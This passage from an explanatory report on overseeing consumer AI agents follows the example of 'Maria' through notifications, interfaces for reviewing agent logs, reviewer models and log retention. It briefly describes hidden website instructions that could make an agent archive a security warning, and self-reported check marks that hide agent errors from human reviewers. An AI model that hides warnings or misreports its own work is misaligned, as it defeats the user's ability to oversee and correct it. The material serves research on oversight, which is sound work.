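The second version's extra length is not necessarily a drawback. In experiments for the FCA on the wording of bank alerts, longer, more informative messages did better than shorter ones that left information out. The experiments compared only fairly short messages, so the result doesn't support sending all 42 log entries to Maria's phone. Markert and colleagues found that nearly all real login notifications explained what to do about an unfamiliar login, but only 9% had a button for reporting whether the login was legitimate.

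An agent can also trigger login notifications. If it signs in to Maria's airline account from a remote browser, the airline may report a login from an unfamiliar place and device. Markert and colleagues mention that apps already cause such surprises when they sign in for a user. Maria would soon learn that her agent usually causes these messages, and she might then dismiss one caused by a thief. The agent's software could help by listing the agent's logins with the time and location that the airline is likely to report.

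### Pages that list logins

Many services also have a page where users can review recent logins and connected devices. Researchers call it an *account security interface*. After a worrying notification, a user can check this page to see whether the same device has logged in before.

Daffalla, Bohuk and colleagues (2023) found in *Account Security Interfaces* that these pages can mislead the people who rely on them. On every service they investigated, an attacker could either hide a login completely or falsify its details. According to University of Illinois course slides on this research, an attacker needs little expertise to disguise a device's location with a VPN or to make one device look like another by changing browser settings. The slides also mention problems for honest users, including confusing terms, imprecise locations and entries that are hard to match to actual devices.

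These problems matter especially when the attacker is a partner or former partner, who may know the victim's location and use the same type of phone. An entry that reads "iPhone, Lisbon" doesn't help if both people own an iPhone and live in Lisbon. *Inconsistent, Incomplete, and Insecure*, a follow-up by Bhattacharya, Daffalla and colleagues, examined the notifications and logs of 100 popular services, the largest such study so far.

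The equivalent risk for an agent is a record whose details come from the agent itself. If the agent's browser identifies itself to the airline as Maria's laptop, the airline's page will list her laptop. An official connection avoids this because the airline can recognise the agent by its access key.

The agent may also be able to remove the warning. Many services send notifications by email, and Maria's agent can read and sort her mailbox. If she has asked it to archive routine messages, it might file away the airline's confirmation before she sees it. Hidden instructions on a website could make it do the same with a security warning. Notifications about the agent should therefore reach her through a channel the agent can't change, such as a message from the operator's app directly to her phone.

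### Too many messages

People tend to respond less to a signal after meeting it many times without consequences. Because of this *habituation*, each unnecessary notification makes a response to the next one slightly less likely. Suppose Maria's agent takes ten consequential actions a day and 2% of them are unwanted. If it notifies her about every action, she gets 300 notifications in a month, of which six need a response. She can dismiss the other 294 without harm.

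This problem is worse with approval requests, because the agent waits until Maria answers and "Yes" is the quickest way to let it continue. In the InkSync experiment, people who had to approve each change still accepted many wrong ones.

The share of requests that users approve is a poor measure of habituation. If 98% of an agent's proposed actions are correct, a perfectly careful user approves 98% of them, while one who taps "Yes" without reading approves 100%. A company could tell these users apart by checking how often they approve actions that turn out to be wrong, or by including a few harmless wrong proposals in a test that users have agreed to.

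The bank and login studies offer only limited evidence on notification volume. Adams and colleagues surveyed customers after several months of alerts. Only 2.4–5.0% of those asked thought the alerts came too often, while 86.3–90.7% thought the frequency was about right. Most customers who had opted out did so because they had no use for the alerts, and many of them mentioned already using online or mobile banking. But an overdraft alert arrives only when an account is in a particular state, and ignoring it can cost money. People may be less patient with an agent that reports every calendar change.

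In Markert and colleagues' study of login notifications, 66% wanted a notification after suspicious activity and 60% after a login from a new device, but only 9% wanted one for every login. Each participant received just one notification from the study, so the results don't show how people's reactions would change with repeated notifications.

### When a notification is worth the interruption

The software therefore needs a way to choose. Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Calm Agent*, write that the timing and prominence of a request should depend on the cost of delay and on what the user is doing. They cite, among other work, a 2007 field study of interruptions by Shamsi Iqbal and Eric Horvitz. A simple rule expresses this trade-off as an expected value. The software notifies Maria if

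q × r × L > c

Here q is the chance that the action is unwanted, L is the loss if it is, r is the share of that loss she can still recover if she sees the notification now, and c is the burden of interrupting her.

For the flight change, suppose q is 0.1, L is the 60-euro fee, and c is 0.50 euros, the value of one minute of Maria's time at 30 euros an hour. During the 24-hour window, r is 1, assuming the airline refunds the whole fee. The expected saving is 0.1 × 1 × 60 = 6 euros, twelve times the cost of the interruption, so the software should notify her.

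After 14:02 the next day, she can no longer recover the fee, so r and the expected saving are both 0. Interrupting her would cost 0.50 euros and save nothing, so the change belongs in the next digest. She still has to know about it before she travels, or she might go to the airport on the original date. Missing the flight is a separate loss with a later deadline, and a reminder the week before could prevent it.

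All these numbers are illustrative, and some would be hard to estimate for a real user:

- The software can often get r from the service, for example from a cancellation deadline or a document's version history.
- L is clear for a fee but not for an email. Nobody knows in advance what it will cost Maria if her client doesn't hear about the new dates.
- The software could estimate q from how often users reverse similar actions, but that leaves out mistakes nobody noticed. The agent's own confidence isn't a safe guide either, because an agent can confidently choose the wrong Ana.
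- c depends on the moment. A message during a presentation costs more than one at a bus stop, and the tenth message of the day probably costs more than the first because it makes Maria more likely to ignore the eleventh.

Rough estimates are enough in a clear case. With the other numbers unchanged, the flight passes the test as long as q is above 0.5 ÷ 60, or about 0.8%. The software should skip the notification only if the agent's estimated error rate on flight changes is below about one in 120.

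The rule compares a notification with telling Maria nothing. If she also gets a digest, the software should count only what she gains by hearing sooner:

q × (r₁ − r₂) × L > c

Here r₁ is the share she can recover now, and r₂ is the share she can expect to recover if the software waits for the digest.

| What Maria gets otherwise | r₂ | Expected gain from notifying her now |
|---|---|---|
| A digest at 18:00 that she always reads | 1 | 0 euros |
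| A digest at 18:00 that she reads half the time | 0.5 | 3 euros |
| A weekly digest | 0 | 6 euros |

A digest at six in the evening would leave Maria 20 hours to cancel the flight. If she reliably read it, the software wouldn't need to interrupt her meeting. But many people never open the records available to them, so the software shouldn't rely on the digest alone. People ignore notifications too. If Maria acted on only 22% of the ones that called for action, as in the login experiment, the 6 euros in the last row would shrink to 1.32 euros, which is still more than the interruption costs.

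The same reasoning shows when to ask first. Suppose a search returns two Anas, and the software estimates a 0.3 chance of choosing the wrong recipient and a loss of 40 euros if that happens. If a correction sent afterwards would recover half the loss, a notification saves 0.3 × 0.5 × 40 = 6 euros on average. A request for approval could prevent the whole loss, saving 0.3 × 40 = 12 euros on average. Asking first is better unless the delay costs more than the extra 6 euros. This assumes that the request shows the full address and that Maria spots the mistake.

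For the itinerary, the diff can help determine whether the software should contact Maria. A digest may be enough if the software detects only that the agent changed a document. If it also detects that the agent deleted a line someone else wrote, q rises and a notification becomes worthwhile.

### Sidekick and Calm Agent

*Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is designed for users who leave an agent running and come back later. While the agent works in the background, a small window stays visible, showing a one-sentence summary, a screenshot and a coloured status. When the user returns to the agent, Sidekick pauses it and replays its main actions with a spoken or written explanation.

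Sidekick sets its window's colour by comparing the screen before and after each action. A second AI model judges whether the result matches the user's request or the agent's current subgoal. The window is green during normal work and turns yellow after more than three failed steps in a row, orange after more than six and red after more than eight. At red, Sidekick stops the agent and waits for the user.

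Thirty participants tested it in eight-minute sessions. They solved arithmetic problems while an agent copied scores into a spreadsheet, and the researchers had instructed the agent to make two errors in each column. Participants lost points for every wrong score, so they had a reason to check.

| What participants saw of the agent | Average number of spreadsheet errors | Average total score |
|---|---|---|
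| An ordinary chat | 2.51 | 148.3 |
| A chat and a small window with text summaries | 2.32 | 138.9 |
| Sidekick | 1.31 | 162.6 |

With Sidekick, about half as many errors remained as with the chat. Participants didn't check the agent significantly more often or for longer, and they did no worse at arithmetic. But Sidekick's advantage over the chat in total score was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). The participants were also young (22.6 on average) and knew they had to watch for mistakes. Maria might be less attentive after six months with an agent that usually gets things right.

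The text window did not produce better results than the chat. Some participants overlooked the text while calculating, and one said that its unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine". A notification that reads "Your agent is working on your trip" could reassure Maria in the same way without giving her any evidence.

The experiment tested all of Sidekick's features together, so it is not clear which helped most. Twenty-one participants praised the colours, but two planted errors in a column are too few to turn the window yellow by themselves. The replay may have helped participants more in finding these errors, because it showed what the agent had typed.

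Sidekick's colours would probably not have warned Maria. The agent intended to email Ana Duarte, and the screen afterwards showed an email to Ana Duarte, so the window would have stayed green.

*Calm Agent* is a proposal for tasks that run for hours while the user looks at them for a few seconds at a time. Jin and colleagues want the user to be able to do three things whenever she returns: change the goal in words, adjust something with a button, or simply check the current state. To support this, the software stores each task as

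T = ⟨G, C, S, A, H⟩

G is the goal, C the constraints, S the current state as far as the software can observe it, A the available actions and H the history. For the Lisbon trip, G would be "move the trip to the following week", and C might include a maximum fare. S would show that the airline has confirmed the flight, A would include cancelling it, and H would contain the steps so far.

Maria could then open the task and cancel the flight without reading the chat. When the free cancellation period ends, the button should change as well. Jin and colleagues argue that the interface must show when an action is no longer available, instead of leaving a familiar button that now does something different. A button labelled "Cancel free of charge" that still worked the next day but cost her the fare would be worse than no button.

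The Orvlet prototype shows each task as a small label at the edge of the screen, which fades after three seconds if nothing needs attention. When the agent needs information, a question appears there without moving the user's cursor and stays until they read or dismiss it. This would suit the choice between the two Anas, if the agent recognised that it had to choose.

Jin and colleagues report no user tests, and Orvlet's examples are playing music, displaying clocks, checking a software project's popularity and comparing share prices. None of these spends money or sends a message, so the prototype doesn't show how well the design would work after a consequential mistake. If the software didn't detect that the email had gone to the wrong person, the label for the Lisbon trip would fade after three seconds like any other.

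They also don't settle how an agent should learn what a user wants to hear about. They point out that an ignored notification doesn't necessarily mean the user doesn't want to be notified. Maria may have swiped away the message about her flight because her client was speaking. If the software treats that as a preference and stops notifying her about bookings, she may never find out why. It should ask her before it turns off a whole category, and ask when she isn't in a meeting.

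## Whether people who review the record find the errors

A notification can get Maria to open her agent's record, but she still has to recognise what is wrong in it. Voters face a similar task with some US voting machines, where they choose candidates on a screen and get a printed ballot to check. Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues ran a mock election in which the machines changed one vote on each printout (*Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*). The 241 participants missed more than 93% of the errors, according to the University of Michigan (2020).

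Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020) concluded in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* that most voters can find errors on their printed ballots but don't look for them. *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* describes a later experiment in which people had to compare the printout with the list of candidates they had voted from. They made four mistakes in 1,440 contests.

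Those voters had a complete list of the right answers, but Maria has only her one-sentence instruction and would have to work out what a correct result looks like. Several recent experiments have tested how well people do this when they are already looking at an agent's record.

### Errors that people missed in the full record

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The researchers, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates websites and shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

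In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan or take over its browser, so the results reflect what the person and the agent did together.

| Task | Wrong results among completed attempts |
|---|---|
| Put a pizza in an online shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| Collect all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

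The one wrong pizza order came from a participant who had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. Reading the log more carefully would not have revealed the error, so the participant needed to check the cart itself.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. The agent had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust the result.

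Nine of the twelve complained that the record was too long, repetitive or hard to follow, so the researchers next tried a shorter one.

### Why a sensible list of steps can mislead

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order.
- A text with citations explained the answer and linked its statements to screenshots.
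- A specification listed *requirements*, which must be true for the answer to be correct, and *assumptions*, which are choices the agent made that affected the answer.

Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. The full record was available beside each summary. Every participant saw two wrong answers and one correct answer with each design.

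| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Correct answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The specification did best, but the percentages for wrong answers correspond to only 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements. Each design also had its own tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones. Participants spent more than two minutes longer on each task with the specification, which may explain some of the improvement.

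Their written explanations suggest why the flowchart did worst. People who accepted a wrong answer often did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A summary of the process mostly shows the plan. An agent can have a good plan, such as "Search the contacts for Ana, then email her the new dates", and still make a mistake in one step.

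Other participants accepted a wrong answer because they saw evidence for it, sometimes without opening all the screenshots. A link can reassure someone who hasn't read what it leads to.

But people also had trouble without the process. They returned to the full record eight times with the specification, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. Eight of them were asked which display would best help them check an answer, and on average they ranked the full record first, although people in the first study had missed many errors while using it.

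### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

The third study tested a new interface that combined the specification with the full record. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Participants could click on a requirement or an assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshot.

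Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with Magentic-UI's original display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as *Hedges' g*, which expresses the difference between two averages relative to how much the individual measurements vary:

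g = J × (M₁ − M₀) / s

M₁ is the average with the new display, M₀ is the average with the original one, and s is the standard deviation, or typical spread around the average. J, which is slightly below 1, corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate the effect.

For example, participants who recognised a wrong answer took an average of 270.8 seconds with the original display and 229.6 seconds with the new one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the 41-second difference is about −0.67 standard deviations. The correction brings this to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, whether positive or negative. (For results covering all answers, the researchers used a version of the formula for repeated measurements of the same people.)

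| Measure | Original display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time when participants recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time for all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when participants missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

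A confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The intervals for time and accuracy include zero, so the new display may have made no difference to either. The interval for confidence after a missed error only just excludes zero.

The difference in accuracy amounts to 37 correct judgements out of 48 with the new display, compared with 35 out of 48 with the original. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the improvement came from accepting all 24 correct answers instead of 22. So the new display didn't help people catch more errors in this sample, and participants who missed an error were more confident that nothing was wrong when they used the new display.

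Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks may be partly responsible. The researchers placed the marks by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported meeting still got a green check mark. Participants also tended to check the easy things, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

*Looks Fine to Me (2026)* describes a similar problem among 36 people who supervised coding agents. They ran tests and inspected the results but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success in finding defects varied considerably.

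Maria would probably do worse than the people in the third study. They had used agents before and were told to check the answers, and many redid the task themselves in the browser. Maria has no researcher beside her and no reason to suspect that half her agent's results are wrong. One participant in that study admitted they could switch off mentally when using such systems. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also cite a study of four software engineers who became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of the assistant's work.

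### Live pages and workflow diagrams

Two other research groups tried to make the record easier to use. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) first examined 96 runs of agents on websites. The runs averaged 12.3 steps, of which a person needed only 3.1 to trace or check the answer. Their system, HANSEL, uses a language model to pick out the web pages the agent relied on. It opens them as live pages, with the agent's searches and filters still in place and the important parts highlighted.

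In one HANSEL example, a user wants the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent searches in Highland Park, a different city. With HANSEL, the user can see the wrong location, change it on the page and get new results without setting the student filter and price order again.

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Trace2Flow, a tool that turns a finished task into a diagram. Each box is a step, and lines show which steps used the results of earlier ones. Users can open a box to see its inputs and outputs. The researchers compared Trace2Flow with a chat interface, modelled on Claude Cowork, that showed a checklist of the agent's progress and the final result.

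The experiments used different tasks and measures. In HANSEL's experiment, participants had to submit the correct answer themselves, which is harder than recognising that the agent's answer is wrong. In Trace2Flow's, participants judged whether the agent had completed the task successfully.

| | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Zhang and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
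| Participants | 12 technology-company employees | 14 people from a university | 20 regular users of agents |
| Comparison display | Full record with screenshots | Answer, source links and list of steps | Chat with progress and result |
| Success when the agent was wrong, comparison display | 13 of 24 (54%) | 17 of 28 (61%) | 7 of 23 (30%) |
| Success when the agent was wrong, new display | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 28 (68%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
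| Change in time | 271 to 230 seconds when participants recognised an error | 168 to 130 seconds when participants submitted the correct answer | Not reported for reviewing |
| Change in confidence or understanding | Confidence from 4.2 to 4.6 out of 7 | Confidence from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7 | Self-rated understanding from 3.9 to 4.5 out of 5 |

With HANSEL, participants' overall accuracy, including on tasks the agent got right, rose from 75.0% to 82.1%. That difference was not statistically significant, but the reduction in time was. With Trace2Flow, the improvement in accuracy was also statistically significant, but every run contained an error, so a participant who distrusted every run would have had a perfect score. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the diagram also makes people reject good work.

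All three groups found that people using the better display still missed between about a third and almost half of the errors. Both experiments that measured review time suggest that a good display shortens it, and both that measured confidence found that a good display raised it. Only Trace2Flow clearly improved detection. This may be because the chat display it was compared with showed much less of what the agent had done, while the other two comparison displays already listed every step. Showing people the steps may help them find errors when they have only seen the result, but rearranging steps they can already see may mostly save time.

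Trace2Flow also helped more with some errors than with others. When the agent sent two groups of news articles to the wrong places, one of six participants noticed with the chat and five of six with the diagram, which showed lines leading to the wrong boxes. In another task, the agent accepted a job applicant whose CV gave a fictional location, although applicants had to live in Europe. Two of six participants succeeded with the chat and only three of six with the diagram. As with Maria's email, nothing in the order of the steps was unusual, so participants had to question the location itself.

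Wu and colleagues watched screen recordings to see how people reached their judgements:

| What participants did | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Looked only at the result | 1 of 10 |
| Looked only at the diagram | 0 of 2 |
| Looked at both but did not compare them | 4 of 8 |
| Compared sources, such as the instruction and the result | 17 of 23 |

More careful people may be more likely to compare sources, so the figures don't prove that comparing them made the difference. But one participant's mistake shows how checking only the result can fail. The participant saw three CVs in the folder and three entries in the final spreadsheet, and concluded that the agent had done its job. The participant likened this to receiving a bank statement, where "you assume the summary is correct without checking each entry".

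HANSEL could make such comparisons less common because it is convenient. In half the trials that ended with a correct answer, participants never left its interface, compared with 5% for the ordinary display. Some mainly checked whether the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were correct. HANSEL also missed about 14% of the pages that human reviewers considered relevant. A user who relies on its selection won't know a page is missing unless the selection is suspiciously small. For one question, an agent had answered from memory without consulting any website, so HANSEL would have had no pages to show.

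### Steps and assumptions for the Lisbon trip

Suppose Maria's client is Ana Costa, and the agent wrote to Ana Duarte. A list of steps might read:

1. Searched contacts for Ana.
2. Selected Ana's email address.
3. Wrote a message with the new travel dates.
4. Sent the message.

Maria would have done exactly the same things, so nothing on the list looks wrong. Here is the same part of the task as a list of requirements and assumptions:

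| Type | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The trip is one week later, 24 to 26 November | Confirmed by the airline and the hotel |
| Requirement | Everyone who needs to know has the new dates | Unknown |
| Assumption | "Whoever needs to know" means the client and the colleagues who share the itinerary | Chosen by the agent |
| Assumption | "Ana" means Ana Duarte at her university address. Another contact, Ana Costa, also matches | Chosen by the agent |

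The last entry gives Maria a question she can answer at once, without reading about the other steps. It works only because it names both people. "Ana is the client" would also be an assumption, and a true one, but it wouldn't show that the agent had picked the wrong Ana.

The second entry should stay "unknown". The software can confirm that the agent sent a message, but not that it reached everyone who needed to know. If the agent could mark this requirement as complete, Maria would see a green check mark beside the mistake she is trying to find.

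It is also unclear whether software can write such a list reliably. In the studies, the researchers wrote the assumptions by hand. An agent that takes the first Ana in the search results may not report having made a choice. The timeline's rule for searches with several matches would catch this case, but it would miss the agent's interpretation of "whoever needs to know", which doesn't appear in any search result. Two participants in the third study worried that a short list of assumptions meant something was missing, but Maria might take it as a sign that the agent had been careful.

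Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and not found, and what it hadn't looked for. For Maria, the software could search her mailbox for everyone who had received the original dates and list those who hadn't received the new ones. That list would include Ana Costa if Maria had emailed her the original dates. The software would be comparing sources, which is what worked best for Trace2Flow's users, who did it themselves.

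Jonas's dietary note needs a different solution. Maria never asked the agent to keep the note, so it wouldn't appear among her requirements, and the deletion didn't come from an assumption the agent could list. Every task should therefore include a standard requirement that other people's text stays unchanged unless the user asks otherwise. A diff of the itinerary can test this, so the deleted line would get a red cross even if Maria never read the diff.

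Finally, Maria should be able to correct an entry. Several participants asked for a way to change an assumption and have the agent act on the change. If she replaces Ana Duarte with Ana Costa, the agent could draft both the new email and the correction. She might also accept an imperfect result, as one participant did after getting five of six tuna recipes.

### A second model that reads the log first

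Since people miss so much, a second AI model could read the whole log and flag the entries Maria should check. Logs often contain evidence it could use. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents (2026)* examined failed runs and found that 72% contained evidence against the error before the failure occurred. No agent used that evidence in 88% of those runs, or about 63% of all the failed runs (0.72 × 0.88). In Maria's log, the search that returned two Anas is evidence of this kind.

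How well a reviewing model finds errors depends on what it can see. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested a small language model as a reviewer on a simulated customer support desk. Mohammadi inserted one fault at a time into correct runs, and four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. When the model saw only the customer's request and the reply, it flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type.

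The reply was the same as in the correct run, so it contained no sign of the fault, even though the result looks like partial success. A model that flags 60% of faulty runs and 60% of the correct runs they came from hasn't detected the faults. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the second rate from the first, which gives zero in this example.

When he gave the model the steps and told it to check each one, it flagged every fault of those four types and none of 100 correct runs. It was much worse at checking the reply. He had inserted four invented promises into replies, and the model flagged one of them every time but flagged only one of the 42 faults involving the other three. A reviewer could therefore check every tool call and still miss a false statement in the agent's message to Maria.

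An ordinary program is often more reliable than a model when the correct result is known in advance. In *OpenComputer (2026)*, a model and programmed checks judged the same 120 computer tasks. The model agreed with human reviewers on 95 tasks, and the programmed checks agreed with them on 113. The model had trouble with mistakes that are tiny on the screen, such as two words in one spreadsheet cell that belong in separate cells. The programs could read the file's contents directly. For Maria, programs should compare the dates and detect deleted lines, and the model should handle questions such as whether a message fits her instruction.

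The main objection to using a second model is that it may make the same mistake as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* showed that a model acting as judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. This made weaker models look more accurate than they were, especially those made by the same company as the judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight (2025)* found that models' errors became more similar as the models became more capable.

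Choosing a reviewer from another company may not solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence (2026)* found that judges from different companies shared errors about as much as judges from the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges (2026)* found that the errors of language models were also correlated with those of models built specifically for making decisions. These papers mostly tested judgements of answers and texts rather than of logs of a person's email and bookings, so it is uncertain how large the problem is for consumer agents.

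In the earlier example, six of the agent's 300 consequential actions in a month are unwanted. Suppose, using invented rates, that a reviewing model flags 80% of the unwanted actions and 5% of the others. Maria then gets about five useful flags and 15 false alarms. If three of the six errors come from a misreading of her instructions that the agent and the reviewer share, the reviewer misses those three and flags 80% of the rest. It then catches an average of 2.4 of the six errors, or 40%.

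Whether this is an improvement depends on what Maria would do without the reviewer. If she never opens the log, finding 40% of the errors is much better than finding none. If she normally checks as carefully as the participants who recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers, but stops checking when the reviewer flags nothing, she may find fewer errors than before. The app therefore shouldn't label unflagged actions "checked" or "safe". The false alarms may also lead her to dismiss the flags. *E-valuator (2025)* points out that such systems usually offer no guarantee about how often they flag a successful run, and proposes a statistical method to limit that rate.

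Giving the reviewer different information may help more than choosing a different model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites earlier findings that a reviewer adds little if it has the same information as the agent it checks. If the second model is given only the instruction and the email to Ana Duarte, it has no basis for flagging the email. If it is also given Maria's earlier messages about the Lisbon project, which all went to Ana Costa, it can flag the conflict and show Maria both addresses. Maria can quickly choose the right one, so the model doesn't have to.

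## What to keep, for how long, and who else can read it

A reviewing model can catch the email to the wrong Ana if it reads Maria's earlier messages about the Lisbon project, but this gives it access to months of correspondence with a client who never agreed to deal with an AI agent. Similarly, a more detailed record of Maria's own is more useful to her in a dispute but reveals more about her and the people she deals with.

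Her receipts cover five actions. Her full trace also contains whatever the agent saw during its 31 reads and its six drafts and failed attempts. With invented details, that might include:

- the results of a mailbox search for "booking", among them an appointment at a clinic
- her travel dates, which tell a burglar when her home will be empty
- the email addresses and phone numbers of both Anas
- two weeks of her calendar, including a job interview
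- Jonas's note about shellfish and nuts, which may mean that he has an allergy.

Jonas wrote his note for a few colleagues, but the trace keeps a copy after the agent deletes the note from the itinerary. That copy lets Maria restore the note, and it also gives the agent's company what may be health information about someone other than Maria.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) uses the term *overbroad logging* for when a company collects more than accountability requires or sets no limits on access and retention. Of the 63 public documents about agents that the paper examined, mostly research papers, 37 clearly described traces or similar monitoring, but only nine clearly dealt with privacy or surveillance. One person did most of the coding, and the sample favoured documents with a lot of technical detail, so the counts don't show what companies do internally.

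### Four ways to reduce exposure

A company could store a hash of each argument instead of the argument. Maria's receipt for the email would then contain 64 meaningless characters in place of the address, and she couldn't tell which Ana received it. The hash also doesn't reliably hide the address, because a thief who has Maria's 400 contacts can hash every address and look for a match in well under a second. The software can prevent this by adding a secret random value, called a *salt*, before it calculates the hash, but anyone who wants to check the receipt later needs the salt too.

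Hashing has another drawback for the itinerary. If Jonas still has his note, he can use the hash to prove that the deleted line said the same thing, but nobody can recover the line from the hash alone.

A second option is to delete screenshots quickly and keep receipts longer. Screenshots reveal the most because they capture everything on the page, but they may also be the only evidence of what a shop displayed before the agent clicked "Buy". The software could keep the screenshot it took just before each consequential action and delete the rest early. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a stricter approach in a meeting-notes plugin, which deletes the audio as soon as the notes are ready. A participant who thinks the notes are wrong then has no recording to check them against.

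Maria could also keep the log on her own phone or laptop. A thief who broke into the company's servers wouldn't find it, but Maria could lose it along with the device, and other programs there might be able to read it.

Finally, the software could encrypt each entry with Maria's public key and delete the readable copy, much as Sello does with its receipts. The company's employees could no longer browse her log, but they also couldn't explain a suspicious entry unless she sent it to them. Any model that reviews the log would have to run on her device. As with a timeline on her phone, the company would still see the data while the agent is working.

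### Computer History records the user instead

OpenAI's Computer History, released on 13 August 2026, shows how some of these choices work in a real product, although it logs the user's activity rather than an agent's. This optional feature of the ChatGPT app for Mac lets ChatGPT refer to what the user did in other apps and on websites, so she can ask, for example, which document she was working on yesterday. 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle* reports that the feature records clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps. OpenAI says it takes no screenshots, records no sound and leaves out private browsing.

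The feature works in two stages with very different retention periods:

1. The app stores the events on the Mac for up to 48 hours.
2. OpenAI's servers process the events and turn them into "memories", which the app saves on the Mac as text files until the user deletes them.

OpenAI says it doesn't keep the events after processing them or use them for training, 9to5Mac reports. IT Brief New Zealand notes an exception for legal requirements. It also reports that Computer History doesn't encrypt the memory files, so other programs in the same macOS account may be able to read them. When the app uses these files to answer a question, it sends their contents to OpenAI, according to MacStories.

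The predecessor, Chronicle, used screenshots, which it deleted after six hours while it was running. But OpenAI's *Chronicle* describes its memories as unencrypted files that users could read and modify. Computer History collects less revealing raw material than Chronicle did, but it also keeps the text derived from that material.

This arrangement is reasonable for a memory aid but would be poor for an agent's log, because after two days the user has only a model's summary and can no longer check it against the events. An agent's log should keep the software's receipts longer than the model's summary. The memory files also can't serve as proof if anyone with access to the Mac can edit them.

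Computer History has better deletion controls. Users can delete single items, everything from the last ten minutes, hour or day, or their whole history. They can also exclude apps and websites. OpenAI advises them to pause collection during communications unless the other people have agreed, which makes users responsible for protecting those people. An agent that has to read Maria's mailbox can't pause whenever it finds a message from someone else.

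### Retention periods from real deadlines

A company can derive a retention period from the last day on which someone can raise a problem, plus the time it takes to resolve it. For a payment from Maria's US bank account, the calculation could look like this:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| The agent pays, one day after a monthly statement | 2 June |
| The next statement lists the payment | 1 July |
| The 60 days for reporting an error end | 30 August |
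| The bank's investigation ends, if it takes the maximum of 90 days | 28 November |

The receipt has to last 179 days. Banks normally have at most 45 days to investigate, but Regulation E allows 90 days for some payments, including many debit card purchases.

EU law gives customers more time. They must report an unauthorised or incorrectly executed payment without undue delay once they know of it, and at the latest 13 months after the debit. For the flight change on 3 November 2026, the final deadline is 3 December 2027. The bank then has up to 35 business days to answer a complaint, so the receipt should last until about February 2028. If the bank regards the payment as authorised, Maria needs the receipt to dispute that.

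EU customers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days of delivery, though not from flights or hotel bookings for particular dates. The legal guarantee for faulty goods lasts at least two years. A receipt for a suitcase should therefore be kept for more than two years, while a screenshot of the other suitcases the agent considered could be deleted once the withdrawal period ends.

No law sets a deadline for noticing that an email went to the wrong Ana. There the software can use the dates of the trip. By 26 November, somebody will probably have missed a meeting or been served the wrong dinner. A schedule for the Lisbon request might be:

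| Record | Reason for the period | Delete on |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots and page contents from ordinary reads | One week covers a weekly digest | 10 November 2026 |
| Drafts, failed attempts, contact searches and the screenshots before consequential actions | End of the trip, plus 30 days to complain | 26 December 2026 |
| The text of Jonas's deleted note | End of the trip | 26 November 2026 |
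| The five receipts, without the note's text | Payment deadline, plus time for the bank's answer | 3 February 2028 |

The one-week and 30-day periods are judgements, and a company could defend longer ones. The receipts for the email and the itinerary don't need to be kept until the payment deadline, but keeping all five together lets Maria see the whole request. If her client complains in January that nobody told her about the new dates, Maria can still show that the agent chose the recipient, but the schedule will have deleted the contact search that explains the choice.

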